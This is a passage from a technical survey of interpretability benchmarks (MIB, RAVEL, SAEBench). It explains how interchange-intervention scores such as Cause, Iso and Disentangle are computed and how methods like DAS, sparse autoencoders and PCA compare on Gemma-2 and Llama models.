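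The reported score averages over all three kinds of pair. If a researcher claims that a feature holds the position but it really holds the letter, it will give the right output only when the position alone changes, and score about a third. A feature with no effect will also score about a third, because the output should stay D when only the letters change.

The addition task shows what can go wrong with less varied pairs. Half of its counterfactual inputs are random. The others keep the base input's tens digits but flip the carry. For example, the base input 17+75 is paired with the counterfactual input 11+71. The answer to 17+75 is 92, but with the carry of 0 from 11+71, the algorithm outputs 82. Since 82 is also the answer to 11+71, a feature that holds the tens digit of the answer, or even the whole answer, would pass the test on such pairs without holding the carry.

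On pairs that flip the carry, results for Llama-3.1 at first suggested that the carry appears at the last token in the middle layers. The same procedure failed completely on random pairs, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that the feature probably represents the tens digit of the answer rather than the carry. The pair 17+25 and 30+47 can distinguish the two, because replacing the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second should give 32, while replacing the tens digit of the answer should give 72.

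The random pairs are not enough on their own either, because in about half of them the two sums have the same carry and nothing should change. A feature with no effect scores about 50% on the random pairs and 0% on the pairs that flip the carry. Its overall score of about 25% is the baseline for IIA scores on this task.

### Why IOI uses a different score

In the IOI example, the model should complete the sentence with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject, who is giving the apple. Earlier research on GPT-2 small found four attention heads that make the model less likely to output the subject. These heads carry two signals about the subject, its name and whether that name comes first or second in the sentence. Swapping the first two names changes the subject's position but not its name.

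Mueller and colleagues swapped the outputs of these heads and measured the logit difference, the score the model gives the indirect object minus the score it gives the subject, before it converts scores into probabilities. They fitted a linear formula to the results:

$$\text{logit difference} = 0.048 + 2.005\,P + 0.768\,N$$

P is 1 if the swapped-in position matches the base input's and −1 if it is the opposite, and N is defined the same way for the name. Without an intervention, the formula gives 2.82. Reversing the name signal gives 1.29, reversing the position signal gives −1.19, and reversing both gives −2.73.

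IIA would miss much of this, because when only the name signal is reversed, the difference stays positive and the model still prefers "Mary". Mueller and colleagues therefore use this formula as the output of the high-level causal model and score a method by the mean squared error between the formula's prediction and the language model's actual logit difference. A lower score is better, unlike on every other task in the track.

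The errors for the two variables also can't be compared directly, even if the formula fits every prompt exactly. On a pair that reverses the position signal, a swap with no effect misses the prediction by 2 × 2.005 = 4.01, for a squared error of about 16. On a pair that reverses the name signal, it misses by only 1.54, for a squared error of about 2.4. An error that would be impressive for the position may therefore mean little for the name.

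### Submissions and the hidden test set

Anyone can download MIB's training, validation and public test data, but a private test set stays on the server. To enter the causal variable track, researchers upload a trained featurizer, its inverse and the coordinate indices for each combination of task and model, along with functions that pick the tokens where the intervention takes place. These have to be functions because the right token's position can vary between inputs. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the letter of the correct option comes later if the question is longer.

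The server then runs the interventions on the private prompts and averages the results over the sets of counterfactual inputs. For IOI, the private prompts use names and objects that do not appear in the public data, so a feature tied to particular names should score badly.

A hidden test set makes it harder to tune a method to the test, but few outsiders have used it. Only one team entered the causal variable track of the 2025 shared task, with two methods. Most of the track's published scores are therefore for baselines run by Mueller and colleagues, who write that they did not search exhaustively for the best settings.

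### The mean over layers and the best layer

For most tasks, Mueller and colleagues test a few token positions in every layer and keep the best position for each layer. They report both the mean score over layers and the score of the best layer. One method can rank above another on the mean but below it on the best-layer score.

On MCQA with Gemma-2, the full-vector baseline finds the answer's letter with 100% accuracy in its best layer, compared with 97% for distributed alignment search (DAS). Averaged over layers, DAS scores 95% and the baseline 61%. The baseline's perfect score is trivial because the activation at the last token of the last layer determines the next token, so swapping all of it has to transfer the answer. In most other places, the letter is mixed with information about its position, and swapping the whole activation fails.

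If a model holds a variable at the tested tokens in only a few layers, even a perfect method will have a low mean score across layers, because the other layers don't contain the variable. The best layer's score is more relevant to a researcher who needs only one place to intervene, while the mean is less sensitive to one layer scoring well by chance and to shortcuts like the one above. The public leaderboard shows scores averaged over layers, token positions and kinds of counterfactual input, which favors methods that work in many places.

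### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders. Researchers had mostly judged new designs by how accurately they reconstruct activations for a given number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this measure gives too little information about whether the latents are useful, and they trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs to test that claim. The autoencoders have between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents and take activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M.

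SAEBench has eight metrics. One measures how well the language model still predicts text when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Others measure whether another language model can describe what a latent responds to, whether a few latents are enough to classify a text, and whether an autoencoder can help remove dangerous knowledge. A metric for "feature absorption" detects latents with arbitrary gaps, such as one that responds to words beginning with S but misses some of them because another latent responds to them instead. The remaining metrics, including one based on RAVEL, measure whether different concepts have different latents. Karvonen and colleagues don't combine the eight into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

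The RAVEL metric covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the language model is most accurate. They train a mask over the latents on 7,000 examples, half requiring the answer to change and half requiring it to stay the same. They then swap the chosen latents at the last token of the entity's name and compute Disentangle on 3,000 new examples.

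They also leave out the reconstruction error, which Mueller and colleagues add back. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02.

| | Original RAVEL | RAVEL in MIB | RAVEL in SAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama2-7B | Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B |
| Entities | Five types, with four to six attributes each | Cities, with three attributes | Cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each |
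| How researchers choose an autoencoder's latents | Classifier trained on attribute labels | Mask trained on counterfactual outputs | Mask trained on counterfactual outputs |
| Reconstruction error | Left out | Added back | Left out |
| Layers | Best of 32 | Mean over layers, and best layer | Layer 12 in the main experiments |

SAEBench uses a supervised method only as a skyline for its RAVEL metric. Karvonen and colleagues trained a subspace with multi-task DAS together with a mask, and it reached a Disentangle score of 0.87. They trained it for ten passes through the data, compared with two for the autoencoders' masks, because it has more parameters to fit. Since a score of 0.87 is possible on these prompts, the language model's own mixing of attributes can't fully explain a low score for an autoencoder.

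### An audit of SAEBench

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests whether SAEBench's metrics can distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones. Chanin had also worked on SAEBench. The paper audits six evaluations, and RAVEL does better than most of them, although some of the tests could not be run on it.

One test was to score the same autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the runs was noise. The autoencoder was a public one for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, with about 65,000 latents.

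| RAVEL score | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |

The last column gives how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be, if each was scored once, to conclude at the 95% level that their true scores differ. For comparison, a smaller public autoencoder for the same layer, with about 16,000 latents, averaged 0.655 on the Cause score. A gap of 0.021 between single runs could easily be due to noise.

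Disentangle is much more stable across runs than the two scores it averages, Cause and Iso. Iso had a mean of 0.736 and a standard deviation of 0.018. If the errors in the two scores were independent, Disentangle would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, more than ten times the observed value. So the errors must nearly cancel, with Cause high in the runs where Iso is low. The likely reason is that the mask differs slightly between runs. If it selects more latents, the swap moves more information, which helps to change the target attribute but also disturbs the others. A comparison based on Cause alone would then partly reflect how many latents the mask happened to select.

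Chanin also tracked the metrics as autoencoders trained. A useful metric should rise, or at least not fall, as an autoencoder improves, but Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation failed this test. In Spurious Correlation Removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example where profession and gender always coincide. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much of the bias disappears. In Targeted Probe Perturbation, they zero the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and check that its accuracy drops more than that of the classifiers for other professions.

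When researchers zero 500 latents, both scores fall during training, so an untrained autoencoder scores higher than a trained one. In one experiment, the Spurious Correlation Removal score fell for two of the four autoencoders even at its standard setting of 10 latents. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

In another experiment, Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design, differing in a single setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven were simple reconstruction measures. RAVEL's Disentangle score was among the seven, but its Cause score was not, and a different variant had the best Cause score with each seed.

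A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this using artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, which made it possible to compute how well an autoencoder had recovered them. On this data, a perfect autoencoder scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. RAVEL couldn't be checked this way because it requires a real language model that answers questions about cities and people. The artificial activations don't come from such a model, and the directions in a real model are unknown.

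Chanin ran a weaker check of RAVEL on Gemma-2 by shuffling the autoencoder's decoder, so that each latent wrote to the wrong direction. The Disentangle score dropped from 0.697 to 0.290. Two metrics based on classifiers and the one based on descriptions of latents hardly changed, because they never use the decoder. A swap with no effect scores 0.5. The drop below that makes sense because SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error, so a broken decoder also damages answers that should stay the same. RAVEL can detect a badly broken autoencoder, but no one has tested whether a small gain in Disentangle means that an autoencoder has recovered more of the model's real concepts.

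## Can one attribute be changed without changing the others?

RAVEL's Cause score measures whether a swap changes the target attribute, and its Iso score measures whether the swap leaves the other attributes unchanged.

### The three scores

Let A be the target attribute, F the feature that is supposed to hold it, and A(b) and A(c) the values of A for the entities in the base and counterfactual inputs. With the notation used earlier for interchange interventions, the scores that Huang and colleagues define are

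$$\mathrm{Cause}(A,F)=\mathbb{E}_{(b,c)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[N_{F\leftarrow c}(b)=A(c)\big]\quad\text{where } b \text{ asks about } A$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A,F)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathbb{E}_{(b,c)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[N_{F\leftarrow c}(b)=A^*(b)\big]\quad\text{where } b \text{ asks about } A^*$$

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A,F)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A,F)+\mathrm{Iso}(A,F)\big]$$

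Here 𝔼 is the average over pairs of inputs. Suppose a researcher tests a continent feature on ten prompts each about continent, country and language. The continent changes to the counterfactual city's on 8 prompts, the country stays the same on 9, and the language on 5. Cause is 0.8, Iso is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7, and Disentangle, their average, is 0.75.

Iso is an average over the other attributes, so it can hide a large effect on one of them. For a city, which has five other attributes, a feature that always changed one and never changed the other four would still have an Iso of 0.8.

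### Swapping everything and swapping nothing

A swap with no effect scores about 0.5 on Disentangle because Iso is 1 and Cause is 0. Swapping the whole activation also scores about 0.5 if the model takes on everything about the new city, because Cause is then 1 and Iso is 0.

The floor is higher when entities share values. Let s be the probability that the two entities have the same value for an attribute. The Cause score for the continent counts a pair like Paris and Rome as a success even if nothing is swapped. Swapping nothing then gives

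$$\mathrm{Disentangle}=\frac{1+s_A}{2}$$

and swapping everything gives the same expression with s averaged over the other attributes. If cities were spread evenly over six continents, s would be 1/6 and the floor for the continent 0.58. An uneven spread raises it. With 40% of the cities in Asia, 30% in Europe and 30% in North America, s is 0.34 and the floor is 0.67.

The effect probably shows up in MIB, where Mueller and colleagues report that the full-vector baseline, at its best layer, scores 62% on continent in both models, compared with 53% to 57% on country and language. A swap that changes nothing would score 62% on continent if about 24% of the city pairs shared a continent, which is plausible. The 70% that a mask over principal components gets on continent in Gemma-2 would then be 8 points above the floor, rather than 20 points above a floor of 50%.

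In the original RAVEL, the floor seems to be lower for at least some attributes. A physical object's size has only four possible values, so randomly paired objects would share a size at least a quarter of the time. But the mask over neurons for size changed almost nothing, with a Cause score of 2% and an Iso score of 98%, so nearly all the pairs must have had different sizes. For texture, which has two values, a similarly inactive mask still had a Cause score of 30%.

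### Why the full swap scores 40 instead of 50

On RAVEL with Llama2-7B, the full-vector baseline scored 40.5% on unseen entities (the Entity split) and 39.5% on unseen prompt templates (the Context split), both below the supposed floor.

The floor assumes that every answer after the swap belongs to one of the two entities. Suppose that a share p_b of the answers keep the base entity's value, a share p_c take the counterfactual entity's value, and a share p_o match neither. A full swap is the same intervention whatever the target is. Averaged over all target attributes, its Cause score is therefore p_c and its Iso score is p_b, provided the two scores use similar prompts and the entities share no values. Then

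$$\mathrm{Disentangle}=\frac{p_b+p_c}{2}=\frac{1-p_o}{2}$$

A score of 40.5% means that about 19% of the answers were wrong for both entities, and a score of 39.5% means that about 21% were. If some pairs share values, the true proportions are higher.

Part of this is the language model's own error rate. Without any intervention, Llama2-7B answers 94% to 97% of the prompts correctly, depending on the entity type. The rest must come from the swap, which replaces the activation at only one token and one layer. Names often have several tokens, and the earlier ones still carry information about the base entity. For Nobel laureates, the last token of a surname may not carry enough information about who the person is. On unseen laureates, no method in the comparison transferred the birth year more than 2.3% of the time.

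A full swap also moves information about the surrounding text. For example, the activation for "Tokyo" may come from a Wikipedia sentence and go into a JSON prompt, and this mismatch could disrupt the answer. The results for principal component analysis (PCA) fit this explanation. PCA usually did best with the largest number of components, which made its swaps close to full ones, but its Cause score for unseen cities was only 42%. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps a smaller part of the activation, scored 73%.

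### What happens as the feature grows

Huang and colleagues tested each method with three feature sizes, swapping from about 1% to about 50% of the available coordinates. Larger features generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores.

A method that picked coordinates at random would be expected to show this pattern, since each added coordinate would bring in some of the target attribute and some of everything else. A good method should gain Cause faster than it loses Iso. Multi-task DAS (MDAS) did this best, reaching high Disentangle scores with a feature of about 4% of the dimensions. On the development data, however, both DAS and MDAS did best for most attributes with larger features, of 512 or 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096. The adversarial probe usually needed only 32 or 128 dimensions for attributes that a linear classifier could predict well.

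Masks have no fixed size, so the researchers varied the penalty on the number of selected neurons. The multi-task mask generally worked better without a penalty. Its isolation terms already discourage selecting neurons that affect other attributes.

### What the isolation loss buys

Adding the isolation terms to DAS raised the Disentangle score by 3.6 points on unseen entities and 8.3 points on unseen templates. For masks over neurons, the gains were 1.5 and 4.1 points. These modest gains combine two large changes in opposite directions in the averages over the five entity types.

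| Test split | Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen entities | DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 |
| Unseen entities | MDAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 |
| Unseen templates | DAS | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| Unseen templates | MDAS | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

MDAS lost about 15 points of Cause on each split and gained 23 or 32 points of Iso.

The benefit also depends on the entity type. On unseen templates, Disentangle rose from 46.5% to 69.2% for laureates. For cities it rose by more than 11 points on both splits, but for verbs it did not rise. DAS found a feature that changed an unseen verb's past tense 92% of the time (Cause) but left the other attributes alone only 12% of the time (Iso). With the isolation terms, Iso rose to 88% but Cause fell to 1%. A likely reason is that the past tense, the singular form and the pronunciation all depend on which verb it is, and the model may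 not store them separately at that token. If so, training can satisfy the isolation terms most easily by finding a feature that does almost nothing.

Cities show the isolation loss at its most useful. The scores below are for unseen cities.

| Target attribute | DAS Cause | DAS Iso | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
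| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

Huang and colleagues drew a heat map for each method to show which attributes change when another is swapped. Each column is the attribute whose feature they swapped, and each row is the attribute the prompt asked about. An entry of 0.62 in the continent column and the time zone row means that swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62% of the time. A perfect method would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, apart from shared values.

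In the DAS map, swapping the feature for any city attribute also changes the continent and the time zone. The time zone changes partly because most of the dataset's time zone labels, such as "Asia/Shanghai", begin with a continent. In the MDAS map, swapping the feature for one attribute usually has little effect on the others.

### The pairs that stay together

No supervised method could separate the city attributes country and language, or latitude and longitude. Swapping a feature for one attribute in a pair also changed the other, even with the isolation loss. But the methods could separate language and continent. The pattern was the same for the adversarial probe, DAS, MDAS and both kinds of mask, although their training objectives differ.

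The Iso scores in the table barely reflect whether latitude and longitude change together. For latitude, MDAS has an Iso score of 91.4%, 8.6 points below a perfect score. If all of that loss came from longitude, one of the five other attributes, longitude would have been wrong in 43% of its tests. Latitude changed as intended only 48% of the time, so longitude could be changing with it almost every time while Iso stays above 90%.

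How well a method can change one attribute without changing the others also depends on the layer. For the country feature, MDAS had a low Cause score on unseen cities in the early layers, which suggests that it had learned something specific to its training cities. From layer 8 on, Cause was fairly high, but Iso was only about 0.5. Iso rose to about 0.8 by layer 16, the middle of the model, where Disentangle was highest. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar peak for city attributes in another model, Llama3-8B, at around layer 15 of 32.

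### A weak method or tied attributes?

When a method can't isolate an attribute, it may have missed a feature that exists, or the model may not represent the attribute separately from the others at the place where the researcher looked. For instance, if the model works out a city's language from its country, any successful change to the country should change the language too.

Some attributes that MDAS failed to isolate were evidently separable, because HyperDAS, a stronger method, isolated them better. HyperDAS is a second neural network that reads a description such as "the country of a city" along with the language model's activations on both prompts. It then selects the tokens to swap and adjusts a 128-dimensional subspace to suit the attribute, whereas MDAS always intervenes at the last token of the entity's name. Averaged over RAVEL's five entity types, HyperDAS scored 84.7% on Llama3-8B,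 compared with 76.0% for MDAS. For cities, it raised Cause from 55.8% to 70.8% and Iso from 77.9% to 93.9%.

But a more powerful method can also score well without finding the variable. HyperDAS could have learned to check whether the base prompt asks about the target attribute and to do nothing if it doesn't. It would then get a perfect isolation score without isolating a feature, so Sun and colleagues hid the part of the base prompt that names the attribute. They also tested a version meant to read and write a concept at the same tokens, as expected if the concept has a definite location. This version averaged only 76.9%, about the same as MDAS, mainly because it did badly on verbs. On cities it averaged 83.9%, slightly better than the unrestricted version's 82.4%, so the improvement on cities doesn't depend on reading from one place and writing to another.

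Unsupervised methods have also improved. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that their new dictionary method, BeFOND, has a higher Disentangle score on RAVEL in Gemma-2 2B than the sparse autoencoders they tested. Its score kept rising as they enlarged the dictionary, while the others mostly levelled off. Those autoencoders had therefore not reached the highest score possible in this model.

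The best evidence that the model ties attributes together is that five methods failed on the same pairs. A sixth, HyperDAS, also learned nearly the same subspace for latitude and longitude. But the five methods all look for features among linear directions or single neurons, and all intervened at the same token. HyperDAS can choose its tokens but also assumes linear directions. If country and language were separable only along curved coordinates, all six methods would fail to separate them.

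In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared ways of changing a grammatical property inside BERT, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They used separately trained probes to check whether the property had changed and whether another had stayed the same. Non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and a linear one in layers 10 to 12. BERT is a small, older model and grammatical number is a simpler variable than a city's language, so this shows only that linear methods can miss something in earlier layers.

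High overall scores also don't show whether country and language can be changed separately. In MIB, a country feature that always changed the language too, but never the continent, would score about 75%. It would pass all of the country prompts, which make up half of the total, and half of the others. At its best layer, DAS scored 64% to 70% for country and language, and 83% to 85% for continent. The skyline of 0.87 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained on Gemma-2 is inconclusive too, because the average over their six attributes would be about 0.92 if country and language always changed together and all the other attributes could be separated perfectly. Testing whether the two can be separated would require reporting each pair of attributes separately for the stronger methods, as the heat maps do for the older ones.

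On current evidence, weak methods account for much of the failure to isolate city attributes. But country and language are more likely than not linked in the model itself at the entity's last token, as are latitude and longitude, at least among linear features.

### Is a plain average the right summary?

The Disentangle score is an average that weights Cause and Iso equally, so an inactive feature looks mediocre instead of useless. When Sun and colleagues trained the same-token version of HyperDAS on all five entity types at once, its Cause scores were 2% to 22% and its Iso scores were 95% to 99%. It rarely changed any attribute, yet its Disentangle score was 54.8%.

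Canby and colleagues use a measure that penalizes this. Their completeness score is one minus the distance between a probe's prediction after the intervention and the intended value. Their selectivity score is one minus the change in a probe's prediction for another property, divided by the largest change possible. Suppose the aim is to make the subject plural, and the probe afterwards gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is 0.9. If the probability that another noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the change is 0.3 out of a possible 0.8, and selectivity is 0.625. They combine the two with a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

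$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

In this example R is 0.74, close to the plain average of 0.76. If an intervention does nothing, C and R are both 0, while the plain average is 0.5.

The plain average and the harmonic mean give the same ranking of the six methods that Canby and colleagues compared in BERT's last layer. The choice matters more in RAVEL. The results below use the harmonic mean of Cause and Iso for each entity type, averaged over the types, instead of the plain average.

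| Test split | DAS, plain | MDAS, plain | DAS, harmonic | MDAS, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen entities | 56.5 | 60.1 | 52.4 | 45.3 |
| Unseen templates | 57.3 | 65.6 | 55.4 | 60.2 |

By the harmonic mean, DAS does better than MDAS on unseen entities, largely because MDAS falls to 16% on verbs. The comparison is a little unfair to both methods because Huang and colleagues chose the feature sizes that gave the best plain average. MDAS might well recover some of the loss if the sizes were chosen for the harmonic mean. On cities, MDAS does better by either measure.

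A harmonic mean also has weaknesses. It still gives a swap with no effect a score above zero when some pairs share a value. If 24% of city pairs share a continent, for example, such a swap has a Cause of 0.24, an Iso of 1 and a harmonic mean of 0.39. Dropping the pairs with equal values would fix this under either measure. Completeness and selectivity, as defined here, also depend on what a probe can read from the activation, while Cause and Iso depend on what the language model answers.

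Both kinds of mean represent each method by its score at one setting. A Pareto curve instead plots Iso against Cause across all feature sizes, keeping only the settings that no other setting beats on both scores. Karvonen and colleagues similarly recommend training several sparse autoencoders at different levels of sparsity and checking whether a new design improves the whole frontier. On a plot of Iso against Cause, swapping nothing and swapping everything are the two ends of a diagonal, and a method is useful to the extent that its curve rises above that diagonal.

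A curve takes more training runs, and two curves may cross, in which case neither method is better overall. A researcher could still use the curves to choose a method for a particular purpose. Someone who wants to edit a fact without side effects needs the method with the higher Cause when Iso is near 1, while someone who wants to capture everything the model uses for an attribute needs the one with the higher Iso when Cause is near 1.

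## Which methods win when tested side by side?

Two studies provide most of the side-by-side evidence. Huang and colleagues ran RAVEL on Llama2-7B in 2024, and Mueller and colleagues ran the causal variable track of MIB on newer models in 2025. Distributed alignment search (DAS) or its multi-task version comes first in both. The ranking of the other methods is less consistent, and several published scores are close to what a swap with no effect would get.

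### RAVEL on Llama2-7B

These are Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five entity types, with each method at its best layer.

| Method | Supervision for building coordinates or mask | Unseen entities | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector baseline | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
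| Adversarial probe (RLAP) | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | Counterfactual outputs | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask over neurons | Counterfactual outputs | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Counterfactual outputs | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | Counterfactual outputs | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that more supervision gives better results, and the table broadly supports this. On unseen entities, the four methods trained on counterfactual outputs score highest. But the probe beats the autoencoder by only 0.2 points on unseen entities, and on unseen templates it beats the plain mask over neurons, even though the mask had stronger supervision.

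A swap with no effect scores about 50. PCA and the autoencoder score below that on both splits, and the probe and the plain mask each score below it on one. These methods may still have found something, because a feature that changes the target half the time and disturbs the other attributes half the time also scores 50. But the averages give no reason to prefer them to leaving the model unchanged. MDAS scores 10 points above the no-effect swap on unseen entities and 16 points above it on unseen templates.

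This 2024 result comes from a 2023 model, with interventions only at the last token of the entity's name. Huang and colleagues warn that a different architecture or training procedure could favor different methods, and advise rerunning RAVEL on any new model.

### MIB on newer models

MIB repeats part of RAVEL on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B and adds other tasks. The scores below are interchange intervention accuracies (IIA) in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses.

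| Variable | Model | Full vector | Mask over principal components | Mask over SAE latents | Mask over neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, continent | Gemma-2 | 48 (62) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 66 (71) | 75 (85) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 53 (62) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) |
| RAVEL, country | Gemma-2 | 49 (57) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 53 (65) | 57 (67) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 47 (53) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
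| RAVEL, language | Gemma-2 | 45 (56) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 54 (58) | 62 (70) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 47 (57) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| MCQA, answer letter | Gemma-2 | 61 (100) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 84 (99) | 95 (97) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 77 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 86 (100) | 94 (100) |
| MCQA, position | Gemma-2 | 44 (77) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 63 (84) | 77 (93) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 46 (68) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) |
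| ARC, answer letter | Gemma-2 | 63 (100) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 82 (99) | 88 (94) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 68 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 85 (100) | 88 (99) |
| ARC, position | Gemma-2 | 43 (74) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 63 (80) | 76 (88) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 47 (72) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 69 (82) | 74 (84) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma-2 | 29 (35) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 33 (43) | 31 (35) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 35 (45) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |

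MIB scores indirect object identification (IOI) by squared error, so its results do not fit in a table of accuracies.

A swap with no effect scores higher on some of these tasks than on others. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) added a baseline that swaps a random subspace of the same size as the one DAS learns. It scored 33% on position and 26% on the carry, close to what a swap with no effect should get. On the answer letter it averaged 16% to 19% in these two models. On the RAVEL rows, a swap with no effect should get about 50%, except on continent, where it should get more.

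Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best and that SAE latents are no better than neurons. On layer averages, DAS leads in 15 of the 16 rows, all except addition in Gemma-2. On best-layer scores, it beats the mask over neurons in 11 rows, ties in one and loses in four. Three of those four are answer-letter rows, where even the full vector reaches 100%, so these rows can't distinguish good methods from bad ones. The fourth is addition in Gemma-2, where the mask leads by 43% to 35%.

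The claim about SAE latents also holds, since the mask over neurons has a higher layer average than SAE latents in every row. At the best layer, SAE latents score higher in three rows, by one point each. Gaps that small mean little because each score comes from a single training run. When Muratore and Mathis repeated their method three times at one layer on the multiple-choice task (MCQA), the results varied by about 0.9 points.

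Whether PCA or SAE latents score higher depends on the task. SAE latents lead by one to three points on RAVEL and by about 15 on the MCQA answer letter, while PCA leads by 8 to 17 points on the ARC science questions. The likely reason is the amount of data, because MCQA has only 110 training examples and ARC has 2,251. PCA can't find more directions than it has activations to learn from, and activations in Gemma-2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a few hundred prompts leave most of the space uncovered. The public autoencoders had already learned their latents from large amounts of text. ARC and MCQA questions share the same four-option format, which makes this explanation more convincing. But the amount of data doesn't explain why PCA still beats SAE latents on MCQA position at the best layer, by 81% to 65% in Gemma-2 and 74% to 65% in Llama-3.1.

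### Newer entries

The 2025 shared task added two extensions of DAS that use non-linear steps. They raised the layer averages on RAVEL in Llama-3.1 by 8 to 12 points.

Unsupervised methods have moved closer to DAS on some variables. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture of factor analyzers, which sorts activations into regions, each with a center and a few directions along which activations vary. A mask trained on counterfactual outputs selects among the centers and directions, as is done with SAE latents.

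| Variable | Model | SAE latents | Mixture of factor analyzers | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Country | Gemma-2 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Language | Gemma-2 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| MCQA, position | Gemma-2 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

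The method beats SAE latents in every row and DAS by half a point on continent. The lead over DAS is not meaningful, because Shafran and colleagues scored the method on MIB's validation data but copied the other scores from Mueller and colleagues. On position, the method trails DAS by much more. When they let the mask choose only centers in Gemma-2, the RAVEL scores hardly changed, but MCQA position fell from 80% to 39%, not far above its floor of 33%. Knowing which region an activation falls in seems to be enough to identify a city's continent, but not to identify which of four options is correct.

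Muratore and Mathis changed the training signal instead. Their method learns a linear subspace, as DAS does, but doesn't require the researcher to write a high-level causal model. For the position variable, the researcher lists the possible answers (the prompt's four option labels, in order) and specifies that a swap should carry over the counterfactual prompt's choice. The training target is then the language model's own probabilities on the counterfactual prompt. Outside RAVEL, the method matched or beat the published DAS score at the best layer in 10 of 12 cases, including those from a third model, Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Averaged across layers, it beat DAS in seven of those cases and did worse in five. It trailed DAS on every RAVEL variable.

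Those wins come partly from more training. The published DAS baselines learned only from MIB's prepared pairs and took fewer training steps. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same data and amount of training, the methods performed about equally, so the published scores understate what DAS can do.

They also found a difference that MIB can't measure because it drops prompts the language model gets wrong. On ARC questions in Gemma-2, they trained one subspace on the correct answers and another on the model's own answer probabilities. The subspace trained on correct answers had a slightly higher MIB score, 71.5% to 70.0%. But on 111 held-out pairs in which the model had answered the counterfactual question wrongly, swapping the subspace trained on the model's probabilities carried over the wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for the other. If the aim is to explain what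 the model does, including its mistakes, the second result matters more.

### When a part beats the whole

In many rows of the MIB table, DAS scores far above the full vector even though it swaps only part of the activation. A good method should do this for the position variable in MCQA, because swapping the full vector also moves the letter and so gives the wrong output on some pairs. But it is not always a good sign when a learned part of the activation outscores the full vector.

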